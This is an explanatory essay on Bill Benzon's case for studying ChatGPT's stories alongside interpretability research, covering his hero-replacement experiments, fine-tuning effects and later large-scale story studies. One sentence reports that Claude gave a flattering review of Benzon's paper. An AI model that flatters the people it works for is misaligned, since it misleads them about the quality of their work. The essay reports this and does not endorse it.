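# Bill Benzon's case for studying language models through their stories as well as their internals

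## What Benzon proposes and the background it needs

Bill Benzon, an independent scholar trained in literary study and cognitive science, argues that the stories a large language model (LLM) writes are evidence about how it works inside. An LLM is a neural network trained to predict the next piece of text, and it writes by making that prediction repeatedly. Engineers write the training software, but nobody writes the rules by which the finished network produces a sentence or a plot. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain a model's behavior by finding the internal parts and computations that produce it. Benzon thinks they will not get far unless someone also studies the texts carefully. He tried the idea on OpenAI's ChatGPT between December 2022 and October 2023, so his observations concern those early versions, though he was still making the general case in January 2026.

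Benzon came to the subject through Coleridge's "Kubla Khan". On his profile at LessWrong, a forum where people argue about AI and its risks, he recalls discovering in the early 1970s that the poem had an elaborately symmetrical structure, and deciding to find the mechanisms behind it. He says he failed, but the attempt led him to study brain, mind and culture. He earned a PhD, taught at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute and left long ago. Since then he has published articles, trade books on music and computer graphics, and many working papers and posts on his blog, New Savanna. In *Why I hang out at LessWrong*, a post of August 2023, he calls himself a "ronin intellectual", after the samurai who had no master. He had begun posting on LessWrong in June 2022, and found its members clever and civil but too little interested in existing scholarship. He had a similar complaint about the companies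 that build the models. In *Hallucinations*, an April 2023 post on the linguistics blog Language Log, Victor Mair called Benzon "our most prolific humanistic commentator about GPTs" and quoted a note in which Benzon said the builders "seem to have little interest in or knowledge about language itself".

### How a language model works, and how researchers look inside one

People use "language model" loosely for three things that *How do LLMs work?* (2025) separates. The language model proper takes some text and gives a probability for each possible continuation. A completion engine uses those probabilities to pick a continuation. The chatbot is the product a person talks to. Given "The quick brown fox", the engine might add "jumps over the lazy dog", or something odder. It works in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and after each one it runs the model again on the lengthened text.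 The probability of a whole text of n tokens is therefore a product:

p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × … × p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

Whatever grip a model has on plot or character can reach the page only through those factors, one token at a time.

Training starts from a network with random connection strengths. In the example from *Process vs. Product*, the software feeds in "The capital of France is", checks the output, and adjusts the connections to make "Paris" more probable. The usual penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, which is about 0.69 for a probability of one half and about 0.11 for nine tenths. After a vast number of these adjustments, the network's adjustable numbers, called parameters, carry a great deal of information about the training text. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters.

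A network at this stage continues documents. OpenAI turned it into a chatbot by training it further on examples of good answers and on people's preferences between answers, a method known as reinforcement learning from human feedback. Benzon studied the chatbot and assumes this fine-tuning had some effect on the kinds of stories it tells.

Looking inside means examining parameters and activations, the numbers a network computes while it processes a particular text. In *Generative Theories, Pretrained Responses* (2024), Seth Perlow, who teaches English at Georgetown University, describes ablation, a technique in which researchers remove a section of the parameters and check what the model can no longer do. He compares it to learning about the brain from Phineas Gage, the railroad worker who had an iron rod driven through his skull in 1848. A less destructive tool is the sparse autoencoder,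 a second network that approximates a list of activations x as a weighted sum of stored directions, x ≈ h₁d₁ + h₂d₂ + …, with nearly all the weights h at zero. The directions form what *Methodological disaster zone* calls "a dictionary of features". Researchers commonly work out what a feature stands for by reading the passages that activate it.

### The olive-pitter

Benzon stated his proposal most plainly in a short note on method, dated October 13, 2023, which accompanied twenty stories that ChatGPT had written in response to the one-word prompt "story". He wrote that investigating the texts and investigating the mechanism are "necessary and complementary".

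Benzon made a preliminary argument ten days earlier in *What would it mean to understand how a large language model works* (2023). By "understand" he means what people ordinarily mean when they say they understand toasters and cars, well enough to design, diagnose and repair them. Someone who opens the hood of a car can make sense of the engine because everyone knows that it powers the wheels and that the wheels move the car. Someone who opens up an LLM lacks this kind of background knowledge, because the model produces language, and how nouns and verbs serve knowledge or entertainment is itself obscure. Linguists disagree about syntax, and they know less about the mechanisms of anything longer than a sentence. Benzon points out that even the 1,860-page *Cambridge Grammar of the English Language* only describes the language and doesn't explain its mechanisms. He sees "almost zero chance"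 of finding those mechanisms by rummaging in LLMs.

The October 13 note makes the same point with an example from Steven Pinker's book *How the Mind Works*. A shopper in an antique store finds a baffling contraption with a metal ring and a lever that lowers an X-shaped blade. Every part makes sense once the shopper realizes that it pits olives. The ring holds the olive, and the blade pushes the stone out at the other end. Benzon adds a second person, with a good feel for mechanisms, who could report how far each part travels, what force moves it and where the stresses fall, but still not know what the device was for. He argues that students of mechanistic interpretability are in that position until somebody works out what the model is doing when it writes, and that the way to work that out is to study the writing.

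The olive-pitter example works because somebody built the device to do one job, so once the shopper guesses the job, the purpose of each part becomes clear. Researchers already know a language model's training objective, but they can learn almost nothing about plots from it. The rest of the model's structure is whatever training happened to produce. Nobody designed that structure for a purpose, and it may not divide into parts that a reader would recognize. A story can divide neatly into a departure, a crisis and a return even if no component of the network handles the crisis.

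Benzon concedes the difference. An LLM has billions of parts, made of bits rather than metal, and no engineer designed it. It "evolved" as a training program worked through a mass of text. He thinks this calls for more work on texts, because the strangeness of the result "makes it imperative" to investigate the structure of what it produces. Without a blueprint, the output is one of the few places to start. He also has a practical reason. A researcher can ask a model for story after story, changing one thing at a time, which no human author would tolerate, and can then look inside the model, which nobody can do with an author in similar detail. His tasks are meant to put "pressure" on ChatGPT until the "joints" in its texts show.

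All this makes a good case for studying outputs, but the shopper is unlike an interpretability researcher, who has had the inputs and outputs all along. Benzon can fairly say that researchers tend to describe text casually, and that someone who has spent decades describing stories would notice regularities they miss. This claim is weaker than saying the study of outputs is "necessary", but it is easier to believe.

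In the October 3 post, Benzon also assumes that whatever the model is doing "has some resemblance to what humans do". He reasons that nothing could imitate human language so well without having absorbed some approximation of the human mechanisms. This infers similar mechanisms from similar output, but different mechanisms can produce the same output. Benzon treats the assumption as a working default because it gives him "some tools to think with", and he says he would have nothing without it.

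One reader answered the post by describing a working railway museum whose staff could take a locomotive apart and remake any piece of it by hand. The reader wrote that nobody understands LLMs that way or ever will. Benzon was more optimistic. He replied that LLMs are no worse than brains in this respect, and that researchers can manipulate and inspect them in ways they can't with brains. He pointed out that neuroscience had moved away from the "grandmother cell", a single neuron supposed to recognize one's grandmother, toward the view that many neurons together represent each thing. He expected significant progress on LLMs within five years, perhaps within two.

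### What "predicting the next word" leaves out

Critics have called LLMs "autocomplete on steroids" and "stochastic parrots", a phrase from the title of a 2021 paper by Emily Bender and colleagues. Benzon rejects both descriptions because he thinks a model needs a great deal of internal structure to produce coherent prose. In *My current thinking about ChatGPT* he says he has no doubt that LLMs work by next-token prediction but doesn't "find it very helpful" as an explanation. He compares it to explaining a laptop by saying what the machine executes. That explanation would be equally true whether the laptop was running a spreadsheet or a chess game.

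Benzon's favorite illustration is the one-word prompt "Story", to which ChatGPT responded with a tale about a girl named Lily in a village below a mountain range. Calling this the natural continuation of the word "story" does not explain why the model keeps producing fairy tales when the prompt allowed anything. Some of the answer must lie in the fine-tuning, which trained ChatGPT to treat a bare noun as a request. The objection otherwise holds, because "prediction" specifies only the input and output. A giant table of memorized sentences would be a predictor, and so would a network that carried some outline of the plot from the first line on. The interesting question is which of these an LLM more closely resembles.

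Outputs can sometimes narrow the choice. Benzon gave ChatGPT fragments from inside famous speeches, cut without regard to grammar, such as "long endure. We are" from the Gettysburg Address. ChatGPT named the speech, but the passage it quoted as the source of the words did not contain them. Benzon inferred that ChatGPT had not searched a stored copy, as a word processor would, and that it had used some kind of associative memory, perhaps a holographic one, in which each item is spread across the whole store. The first inference is sound but adds little, since an LLM contains parameters and no library of documents to search. The second is a guess, and Benzon says it still needs an argument.

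### "Consult a narratologist"

Benzon explained why the person studying the texts should come from literary studies in a comment on *Want to predict/explain/control the output of GPT-4*, a LessWrong post dated March 15, 2023. The post asks how GPT-4 would continue a scene from *Julius Caesar* rewritten so that Caesar stays at home. It argues that to predict the continuation, one should learn about Shakespeare and the late Roman Republic, because knowledge of transformers (the network design behind the GPT models) will not help. Benzon's explanation was that neural networks take on the structure of their training data, and would be of little value otherwise. A network trained on stories has therefore absorbed something of how stories are built, which narratology already studies systematically. He concluded, "If you want to understand how a LLM tells stories, consult a narratologist." He connected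 this to the neuroscientist David Marr's view that complex information systems need describing at several levels.

Henry Farrell, in *Large Language Models As The Tales That Are Sung*, compares LLMs to the oral tradition that Albert Lord studied among epic singers in Yugoslavia, and credits Benzon, among others, with the same comparison. Lord's singers composed their very long songs in performance rather than memorizing them, using stock themes and formulas under rules that Lord called a grammar. Farrell thinks an LLM resembles the tradition rather than the singer, who adapts a tale to his audience. The comparison suggests what a narratologist would look for in a network, though it isn't evidence about how any network works.

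Nobody in the LessWrong thread addressed Benzon's comment directly, though several objections to the post apply to it too. An interpretability researcher thought the fine-tuning data would often be more informative than the original training text. If that is right, an expert on the world's stories may be studying the wrong collection, and ChatGPT's tendency to write fairy tales may come as much from the people who rated its answers as from the fairy tales it was trained on. Another commenter agreed that people learn more from reading the training data than from studying transformers, but was referring to its peculiarities as data. For instance, the way software splits words into tokens accounts for much of the models' trouble with rhyme and puns, and a scholar of poetry would have no reason to suspect this.

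The thread's sharpest complaint was that literary accounts of ChatGPT are "fan theories", when one wants debug access to the machine. Someone had proposed that the best explanation of why ChatGPT calls Paris the capital of France is that Paris *is* the capital of France. The reply was that this doesn't help with further questions, such as which capitals the model gets wrong or whether it represents some cities as near each other. The complaint applies less to Benzon than to the post he was commenting on, because he wants narratology to tell people with debug access what to look for, and they could then report that it isn't there.

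### The appeal to literary critics

Benzon has spent much longer trying to persuade his fellow literary critics. In *Computation, Text, and Form in Literary Criticism* (2025), a working paper built around a conversation with Anthropic's Claude, he faults critics for interpreting what texts mean while neglecting to describe how the words are arranged. He defines form as the arrangement of elements along a string, like colored beads, and uses arithmetic to explain why it matters. Without a convention for the order of operations, 5 × 6 − 3 could mean (5 × 6) − 3, which is 27, or 5 × (6 − 3), which is 15. Spaces, punctuation and larger divisions set boundaries in a text in the same way, and he calls a process that depends on them "computation". Critics do describe form when they mark a rhyme scheme or separate the events of a story from the order in which the plot presents them, but he thinks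 they treat this as a preliminary. In his own study of Conrad's *Heart of Darkness*, he starts from paragraph lengths and finds that the longest paragraph is central to both the structure and the theme.

Benzon presents chatbots as an "existence proof" that thinking of language as computational is fruitful. Chatbots do prove that a machine can write humanlike prose, but they can't settle whether human readers and writers compute in the sense of the parentheses.

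When Benzon announced the paper in March 2025 on Humanist, a long-running discussion list for the digital humanities, James Rovira called its picture of literary analysis "ridiculously reductive". Rovira wrote that it ignored what critics had been doing since at least the 1970s, above all in poetics, where they read as closely as anyone can. He added that LLMs could not replace close reading because they would flatten words that carry several meanings at once. In *on computational literary criticism & a conversation with Claude 3.7*, Benzon (2025) replied that Rovira had plainly not read the paper, which was not about using LLMs to analyze literature. This answers the second complaint. Benzon responded to the first by quoting a 2015 journal introduction by Frances Ferguson and John Brenkman on how unsettled the idea of form remains among critics. But the passage shows critics disagreeing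 over what form is, not neglecting to describe it, and in it Ferguson and Brenkman praise the Russian Formalists, along with Lévi-Strauss and Jakobson's essay on a Baudelaire sonnet, for illuminating literary forms, so it leaves Rovira's point about poetics largely unanswered.

In an essay in *PMLA*, the journal of the Modern Language Association, Perlow also tells humanists that these models need them. He calls them "uniquely equipped" because they are used to ambiguity and because writing prompts is a branch of rhetoric. His reasoning is almost the opposite of Benzon's. Perlow argues that the models have too many parameters to interpret directly, so he turns to rhetoric, theory and aesthetic judgment to deal with systems that remain opaque. Benzon expects researchers to learn how the models work inside, and wants a description of stories ready for them. He also trusts that texts have natural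 divisions to find, while Perlow notes that tokenizers seem to split language in places no reader would choose. Benzon works more like the humanists described in *Provocations from the Humanities for Generative AI Research* (2025), who build general theories from close work on particular objects, such as a poem, an interview or even a language model.

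## How the story experiments work and what they found

In his main experiment, Benzon gives ChatGPT a story it wrote earlier, asks for a new version with a different hero or villain, and compares the two to see what else changed. He reported twelve of these trials in a working paper, *ChatGPT tells stories, and a note about reverse engineering* (2023).

The trials began with a story about a Princess Aurora, which ChatGPT wrote in December 2022 when Benzon asked for a story about a hero. *Stories by ChatGPT* (2023), a collection of his blog posts, lists twelve trials. Eight replaced Aurora with a different hero: Prince Harry, Henry the Eloquent, William the Lazy, William the Fierce, something called XP-708-DQ (twice), a giant chocolate milkshake and a "colorless green idea". The other four kept William the Lazy as the hero and gave him a new enemy: a witch, XP-708-DQ, clowns who kill by laughter,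 or space aliens who dance the calypso.

Benzon puts the two versions in parallel columns, with one row per story segment, and highlights the wording that differs. His scheme for hero stories has five segments. The Donné (French for "given") is the opening situation and establishes what kind of world the story takes place in. In Disturb, something threatens that world; in Plan, the hero resolves to act and sets out; in Enact, the hero deals with the threat; and in Celebrate, everyone rejoices. These are Benzon's own labels, and he warns against taking them for modules in the software. A passage counts as the Donné because of its role in the story, whatever it contains. When he asked for a hero story that began on an iceberg off Antarctica, ChatGPT opened on the iceberg and then put a ship in trouble nearby.

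### The debt to Lévi-Strauss

The procedure comes from the French anthropologist Claude Lévi-Strauss, who worked through hundreds of myths in the four volumes of *Mythologiques*. He analyzed one myth, then compared it with another that was very similar but differed in systematic ways. He called the set of differences a transformation, a term from group theory, a branch of algebra, and continued this way from myth to myth. As Benzon reads him, Lévi-Strauss knew that the parts of a myth constrain one another but could not show it directly. He could only present pairs of myths in which several parts seemed to have changed together.

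Benzon's experiments have the usual advantage over observation because he changes the story himself. When he swaps a princess for a prince and the singing turns into swordplay, he knows which change came first. Two myths from neighboring peoples may differ for any number of reasons, and nobody can say which difference caused the others.

The advantage is smaller than it looks. ChatGPT had the source story in its prompt and an instruction to retell it, so it is no surprise that the order of events survives. The changes that the prompts didn't specify are more informative, though the prompts allowed for those too. The one for Prince Harry ended "Make any other changes you wish." Benzon calls "transformation" a metaphor, and the trials don't show that it is more than that. In group theory, every transformation has an inverse that undoes it, and none of the twelve trials turned Harry back into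 Aurora to see whether the singing returned.

### Aurora becomes a prince, then a robot

| Segment | Princess Aurora | Prince Harry | XP-708-DQ (second trial) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donné | A kind princess with golden hair and a beautiful singing voice lives in a faraway land. | The princess becomes a kind prince with short dark hair and a talent for sword fighting. | A heavily armed robot with kind and gentle programming lives in a faraway galaxy. |
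| Disturb | A dragon that no knight can defeat terrorizes the kingdom. | No change. | Aliens that no spaceship or army can defeat threaten the galaxy. |
| Plan | She travels for days through cold and snow to the dragon's lair. | Only the name and pronouns change. | It travels for light years past asteroid fields and black holes to the aliens' base. |
| Enact | She sings until the dragon is calm. | He draws his sword and wins a long battle. | It talks to the aliens and negotiates a peace treaty. |
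| Celebrate | The people hail her as a champion, and she lives happily ever after. | Nearly the same, except that the dragon is now "defeated". | The people hail it as a champion, and it continues its mission. |

Harry's version differs from Aurora's mainly in the Donné and Enact segments, and the two differences are connected. ChatGPT gave Harry a sword in the opening description, and he uses it on the dragon. Benzon calls this kind of connection coherence. In the robot's version, every segment changes. The prompt never said that XP-708-DQ was a robot, but ChatGPT inferred it from the name, borrowed "a galaxy far, far away" from *Star Wars*, and made the whole world science fiction while keeping the events in the same order.

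Benzon concludes that the extent of the changes depends roughly on how different the new character is from the old one. The changes in vocabulary fit this conclusion, but the plots fit it less well. The robot has powerful weapons but still settles the conflict peacefully, as Aurora did. Harry, another young royal in the same kingdom, is much more like Aurora than the robot is, yet he turns the climax into a fight. So a single scale of difference can't predict both how many words change and what happens in the story.

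Benzon also worded the prompts differently, asking for "the same story" about Harry but "a similar story" about the robot, and a looser request could produce a looser retelling. Wording can't explain all the changes, though, because his milkshake prompt on February 1, 2023, used the same wording as the one for Harry, and details changed in every segment.

Benzon had noticed that ChatGPT seemed to treat each character as having an essence that determined their behavior, so he tested this by naming the essence in an epithet. Henry the Eloquent calmed the dragon by talking to it. William the Lazy was harder to fit into the plot, since a lazy man is unlikely to trek through the snow to a dragon's lair. ChatGPT had the knights deal with the dragon while William offered "guidance and support from the safety of his castle". Benzon notes that some of this has no counterpart in Aurora's story, so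 ChatGPT was doing more than filling in blanks.

In one version of the milkshake story, a heatwave melts the kingdom's desserts, and ice cream and cakes take the place of the knights. In the February version, a monster ruins everyone's mood, the "snacks or treats" can't defeat it, and the milkshake soothes it by pouring syrup. The defenders become food in both versions, but the enemy is different. XP-708-DQ likewise faces a witch in one trial and aliens in the other. Some of the difference between any two versions is therefore due to chance.

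### Two refusals

In the eighth trial, in January 2023, Benzon asked ChatGPT to make Aurora a colorless green idea, and it declined to write the story. The phrase comes from "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously", a sentence the linguist Noam Chomsky made up to show that grammatical English can be meaningless. ChatGPT replied that the phrase was a famous piece of nonsense and that such an idea had no physical properties to use in a story. Benzon took this as a sign that ChatGPT has some sense of what he calls "Realms of Being", meaning that certain kinds of thing belong in certain kinds of world.

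The simpler explanation is that ChatGPT recognized the phrase, which must have appeared in its training data mostly in passages where it is called meaningless. That would be enough to produce the refusal. Asking for a story about an unfamiliar absurdity, such as a sleepy triangular promise, would have distinguished the two explanations. When Benzon tried again on February 12, ChatGPT did tell stories about colorless green ideas, including a realistic one about Chomsky's work.

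The other refusal came at the end of a conversation that Benzon reproduces in *Exploring Lily's world with ChatGPT*. ChatGPT had told him about a village girl named Lily who meets a fish that grants wishes. Over seventeen prompts he had it describe her family, her pets and her cottage, then the king's men conscripting the village's young men, and eventually a successful rebellion. ChatGPT complied each time, in a relentlessly cheerful tone. Benzon then wrote that a flying saucer had landed near the village and a robot called Gort had stepped out, and asked what happened next. ChatGPT replied that Lily's story had "not previously included elements of science fiction or extraterrestrial visitors" and that it couldn't answer within that context.

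This is better evidence for Benzon. Flying saucers aren't a standard example of meaningless language, and ChatGPT had just accepted a war and a revolution, so it wasn't resisting new material in general. But recognizing Gort may still have affected its reply, which began by naming the film he comes from, *The Day the Earth Stood Still*. ChatGPT may have treated the prompt as a question about a film. An unnamed robot would have been a better test. ChatGPT also had no trouble with space aliens when Benzon told it to pit them against William the Lazy. By February 2024 a later version was writing Gort into a bar with the Jolly Green Giant and Groucho Marx, although that story had no consistent world for him to disrupt.

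ChatGPT's explanations for both refusals are generated text and may not describe what caused the refusals. Training can also produce refusals that have nothing to do with coherence. In a series about a criminal named Jack, ChatGPT accepted embezzlement and drug dealing but refused rape and shooting.

### Twenty stories from one word

On October 13, 2023, Benzon gave ChatGPT the prompt "story" twenty times, ten times in a single session and then once in each of ten new sessions. He expected more variety among the first ten stories because ChatGPT takes earlier exchanges in a session into account. The heroine was called Elara in two of the first ten and five of the second ten. Benzon rightly called this check "quick and dirty". If the seven Elaras were divided between the two sets at random, the second set would get five or more of them over one time in six.

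The plots were far more uniform. In nineteen of the twenty stories, somebody ventures into a fairy-tale world, learns something, and comes home to enrich the community. The exception was about a girl named Lily who makes chalk drawings around a city with an artist named Jasper. Because the prompt placed no restrictions on the story, Benzon inferred that ChatGPT was producing its prototypical story, "an abstraction over all the stories" in its training data.

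Fine-tuning, which Benzon concedes had some effect, may account for most of this uniformity. People rating a chatbot's answers are likely to prefer a complete, pleasant and harmless tale, and reinforcement learning can turn a mild preference into a near certainty. In the standard formulation, the training aims for

p_new(story) ∝ p_old(story) × exp(r(story) / β)

where r is the score that a model of people's preferences gives the story, and β controls how close the new probabilities must stay to the old ones. With β at 0.1, a story that scores half a point more than another gains on it by a factor of e⁵, or about 150. A kind of story that was uncommon in the training text can become the usual answer in this way.

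The default had also changed during the year. In the March 2023 Language Log post *This is the 4th time I've gotten Jack and his beanstalk*, Benzon told Victor Mair that "Tell me a story" always brought a beanstalk, a giant and a hero named Jack. He hadn't counted, and his own records contain exceptions, including Lily and her fish. Still, Jack was evidently the usual protagonist then, and Elara had replaced him by October. An average of all the stories in the training text shouldn't change that fast, whereas fine-tuning can change with every release. The comparison is loose, because the prompts differed and OpenAI may have altered the underlying model too.

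A commenter on that post, DJL, suggested that the chatbot had story templates on top of the language model. Benzon asked where the templates would have come from if the language model hadn't learned them. The two positions differ less than they seem to, because fine-tuning adjusts the parameters of the language model itself. The obvious test is to give a model the same prompts before and after fine-tuning, but Benzon couldn't do this with ChatGPT.

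*Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?* (Hamilton and Mimno, 2026) is the closest thing to a repetition on newer models, and its results count against the idea of an average. Hamilton and Mimno collected 20,000 stories from Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, GPT-5.4-Mini and a small version of OLMo, using five prompts like "Write a story." At least one of eleven words appeared in 88.3 percent of the stories. Half had a lighthouse, and 13.1 percent had a character named Elara. Most of the Elaras came from OLMo, while GPT-5.4-Mini used Mara more often.

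Hamilton and Mimno then looked for the source of these words. The name Elara hardly occurs in a collection of 2,700 recent novels. OLMo 3's training data is public, and the name occurs about once per million words in its web fiction, 108 times per million in the stories used to fine-tune the model, and 1,221 times per million in the stories the four models wrote. Even in the fine-tuning data, only 3,053 of 78,958 stories contained any of the eleven words. Hamilton and Mimno suspect that fine-tuning steers models away from copyrighted characters and adult content, toward the few stories that are safe, but they haven't tested this. They counted words and not plots, so Elara may come from fine-tuning while the journey out and back still reflects a great many fairy tales.

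### What Benzon couldn't control

The replacement trials lack a baseline. ChatGPT chooses its tokens partly at random, so two answers to the same prompt will usually differ. To find out which changes Harry caused, someone would have to ask for Aurora's story many times with nobody replaced, count how often each detail changes, and compare those counts with the counts from many retellings about Harry. In his twelve trials, Benzon repeated only one replacement, the robot. He used the public chat interface, so he couldn't set the amount of randomness or see which other words had been likely. OpenAI also kept updating the product and never released the model for others to examine.

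Benzon alone decided where the segments begin and end. He devised the scheme from the stories he was reading, and he knew which character he had replaced when he marked the changes. His choice of boundaries hardly matters for the Aurora story, because each of its five paragraphs is a segment. Another reader might well divide a longer or less tidy story differently. A more important limitation is that all twelve trials derive from this one story, which is very simple and regular.

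By mid-March 2023, Benzon had collected more than 300 stories and was looking for a statistician to help analyze them. By April he had also looked at GPT-4, but he left that work for later, and none of the post titles on his LessWrong profile from December 2023 to March 2026 mentions a rerun of the replacements. He uploaded the working paper to Anthropic's Claude 3.7, as he recounts in *Claude 3.7 evaluates my paper on story variations in ChatGPT* (2025). Claude's review was flattering and called the trials a "perturbation analysis" of ChatGPT's storytelling, but it included no new stories. Nobody else seems to have repeated the replacements on a newer model.

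### Narrative choices on a larger scale

Other researchers have found a method that doesn't depend on a single reader. *StoryScope* (Russell, Rajendhran and colleagues, 2026) started with 10,272 short stories written by humans and used a model to infer a writing prompt from each. The researchers gave these prompts to Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek V3.2, Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5. Including the originals, the collection contained 61,608 stories averaging 4,753 words, far longer than any in Benzon's trials.

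They then used GPT-5.1 to summarize 600 stories under headings from narratology, such as plot, setting and time, and to compare the versions that shared a prompt. GPT-5.1 used these comparisons to write 304 questions with fixed answer options, such as how often the narrative jumps across time, on a scale from 1 to 5. Gemini 3 Flash answered the questions for every story. In a sample of 240, its answers closely matched those of human readers, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.84, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

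Russell and colleagues left out the questions about style and trained a classifier on the remaining 257. It distinguished human stories from AI stories with a macro-F1 of 93.2 percent, a score that balances missed cases against false alarms and counts both classes equally. It scored 68.4 percent at identifying which of the six sources had written a story, compared with 16.7 percent for guessing. Classifiers that read the raw text scored over 99 percent on both tasks, but they could also use the wording. The narrative signal doesn't depend much on wording. When Russell and colleagues had clichés and other telltale phrasing edited out of 278 Gemini stories, the score on those stories fell only from 95.5 to 93.9 percent.

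The AI stories resemble Benzon's. Their narrators spell out the theme in 77 percent of cases, compared with 52 percent for human authors, and 79 percent of the AI stories have no subplots, compared with 57 percent of the human ones. The protagonist's choices settle the plot in 69 percent of the AI stories and 46 percent of the human ones. In March 2023, Benzon had wondered why his hundred or more fairy tales so often came with a moral and why none was sad.

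StoryScope confirms on a large scale that language models have regular habits above the level of the sentence, which Benzon had argued from a handful of examples. It can't confirm his claim that the parts of a story change together, because Russell and colleagues compared different authors working from the same premise, and his claim is about what happens when the premise changes for a single author. But a researcher could test it by asking their questions of several hundred retellings about Prince Harry and several hundred that keep Aurora, and seeing which answers differ.

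## From differences between stories to claims about the model

Benzon starts with changes that his prompts didn't specify, such as Prince Harry's skill with a sword and his fight with the dragon three paragraphs later. Because these changes fit together, Benzon reasons that something in the model makes them fit. In *ChatGPT tells stories, and a note about reverse engineering*, he takes all the changes that accompany a replacement as evidence of an underlying "economy" of coherence. Whatever keeps the parts consistent must do so by altering next-token probabilities.

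Benzon conjectures that the probabilities form a nested hierarchy that follows the levels of the story. Once ChatGPT begins a story, it has a range of possibilities for the whole trajectory. Each segment has a narrower range inside that one, and each sentence has a narrower range still. He thinks training stored this arrangement in the model's parameters. On this account, replacing Aurora with a robot shifts the widest range from fairy tale to science fiction, along with every range inside it. Replacing her with Harry changes only a few of the narrower ranges.

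The earlier text could explain the connection between the sword and the fight more simply. By the time ChatGPT reached the dragon's lair, the story had already mentioned Harry's "strong sword fighting skills", and a model that reads those words needs no separate record of the plot to have him draw a sword. Someone could check this by editing the opening so that Harry is a gifted lute player, giving ChatGPT the altered story up to the lair, and letting it continue. If Harry plays the lute, the connection came from the text. The sword's first appearance is harder to explain this way, because the story did not yet include a fight, but princes in fairy tales often have swords.

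### The conjecture as a formula

Benzon states the conjecture in words. In the following reconstruction, which is not his, z stands for a story trajectory and s for a segment:

P(next token | text so far) = Σ_z Σ_s P(z | text so far) × P(s | z, text so far) × P(next token | s, z, text so far)

The model averages its predictions over the trajectories the story might be on and the segments it might have reached on each, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose Harry has just reached the lair, so the segment is certain and only two trajectories remain, a fight and a soothing. If a fight has probability 0.9, and "sword" has probability 0.3 in a fight and 0.01 in a soothing, then "sword" has probability 0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.01, or 0.271. For Aurora, with the probabilities of a fight and a soothing reversed, it would be 0.039. These numbers are invented, but they show how changing one character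 could affect the wording much later in the story.

The formula is true whatever z and s stand for. By the definition of conditional probability, its three factors multiply to the joint probability of z, s and the next token given the text, and summing over every z and s leaves just the token's probability. If z were the result of a coin toss unrelated to the story, the sum would be 0.5 × 0.271 + 0.5 × 0.271, which is still 0.271. So the formula isn't evidence about ChatGPT. Benzon must instead be claiming that the model has internal states that play the roles of z and s. One would stay fairly steady through a story, the other would change when a new segment begins, and both would affect which tokens come next.

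In *From grokking to a mature science* (2026), a conversation with Claude that Benzon posted that March, Claude's summary of the working paper includes the more specific conjecture that ChatGPT represents two characters as vectors, or lists of numbers, and applies the difference between them to the story as an offset. This would be like the word arithmetic in which earlier researchers found that king − man + woman lands near queen. An offset has a direction as well as a size, so it could explain why Harry changes the climax more than the robot does, even though he resembles Aurora more. But Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*, warn that accounts of analogy as vector addition face objections like those the psychologist Amos Tversky raised against treating similarity as distance. For instance, people's judgments of how similar two things are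 can depend on which is compared to which, while distance is the same in both directions.

### Levels of the story and levels of description

The whole trajectory, its segments and their sentences are levels of a story. Benzon describes ChatGPT itself with three other levels, which he adapted from a 1976 argument by Marr and Tomaso Poggio. The top level is the observed text, including the results of his experiments. The middle level is the structure the model learned in training, which is where he places the nested probabilities. The bottom level is the transformer architecture, which he calls a "virtual machine" because it runs whatever training has produced.

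A segment such as Enact therefore appears at the top level as a paragraph about a fight. If Benzon is right, it also corresponds to a range of probabilities at the middle level. Nothing at the bottom level corresponds to it, since the same architecture could run a model trained only on tax forms.

Benzon places the unknown in the middle because people can already inspect the other two levels. Anyone can read the stories, and engineers designed the architecture and can specify each of its operations. Nobody wrote the middle level of an LLM, whereas programmers wrote and could explain the middle level of a word processor, which lies between the user's command to paste a paragraph and the processor's basic instructions.

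Marr's best-known version also has three levels, but they differ from Benzon's. His computational level covers what problem a system solves and why, his algorithmic level covers the representations and steps it uses, and his implementation level covers the physical parts that carry them out. Benzon's top level only records what ChatGPT did. His scheme has no level for the question of why a language model should solve the problem of telling a story in five segments.

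### From story grammar to story trajectory

In January 2023, Benzon was still using the term "story grammar". He supposed that the network implemented sentence syntax directly, as a computer might run a programming language such as C++, and that the story grammar sat on top, like a word processor written in that language. He had some evidence for the part about syntax, because Christopher Manning and colleagues had found in 2020 that BERT, an earlier kind of language model, learned a good deal about sentence structure, including parts of speech and which earlier noun a pronoun refers to. Benzon thought stories needed something further, since nobody can derive a plot from the rules of syntax.

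On February 2, Benzon told LessWrong readers that he was giving up the term "story grammar". People design ordinary software from the top down, building the lower layers to support the higher ones. A trained network isn't designed this way and has no separate layer for a story program. The term was also associated with an older kind of AI, in which researchers wrote the rules of stories into a program by hand. He replaced it with "story trajectory", a path through the space of the model's possible activations. The path passes through regions that correspond to his five segments, though these regions are not fixed parts of the space.

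The new term avoids an imaginary designer, but it doesn't exclude any text. A story can violate a grammar, because a grammar permits some sequences and forbids others, whereas every text, even gibberish, takes a model along some path through activation space. The idea is therefore informative only if the paths of different hero stories resemble one another in a way that the paths of other texts don't.

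Benzon made it more definite later that month in *The idea that ChatGPT is simply “predicting” the next word*, where he described a trajectory as a valley in an "attractor landscape". An attractor is a set of states that a changing system tends to settle into, as a marble settles into a bowl. If a hero story follows a valley, it should tend to return when someone pushes it slightly off course.

### Does ChatGPT have a plan?

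Stephen Wolfram, who had written a long explanation of ChatGPT, said in a talk that it has no global plan as it writes each word. Benzon objected in the same post, comparing ChatGPT to a jazz musician who doesn't know which notes are coming but knows when the solo has to end. He wrote that the whole trajectory is "in place" when ChatGPT begins.

Several readers replied that ChatGPT has no private memory. It carries nothing from one token to the next except the text, so any plan it has at "Once upon a time" must be worked out again after the next word. One of them imagined writing the first half of a typical ChatGPT story and having ChatGPT finish it. ChatGPT would do so in the usual way, even though it could not have planned the half it didn't write. Benzon answered that ChatGPT had read that half. That is true, but it means the plan comes from the text.

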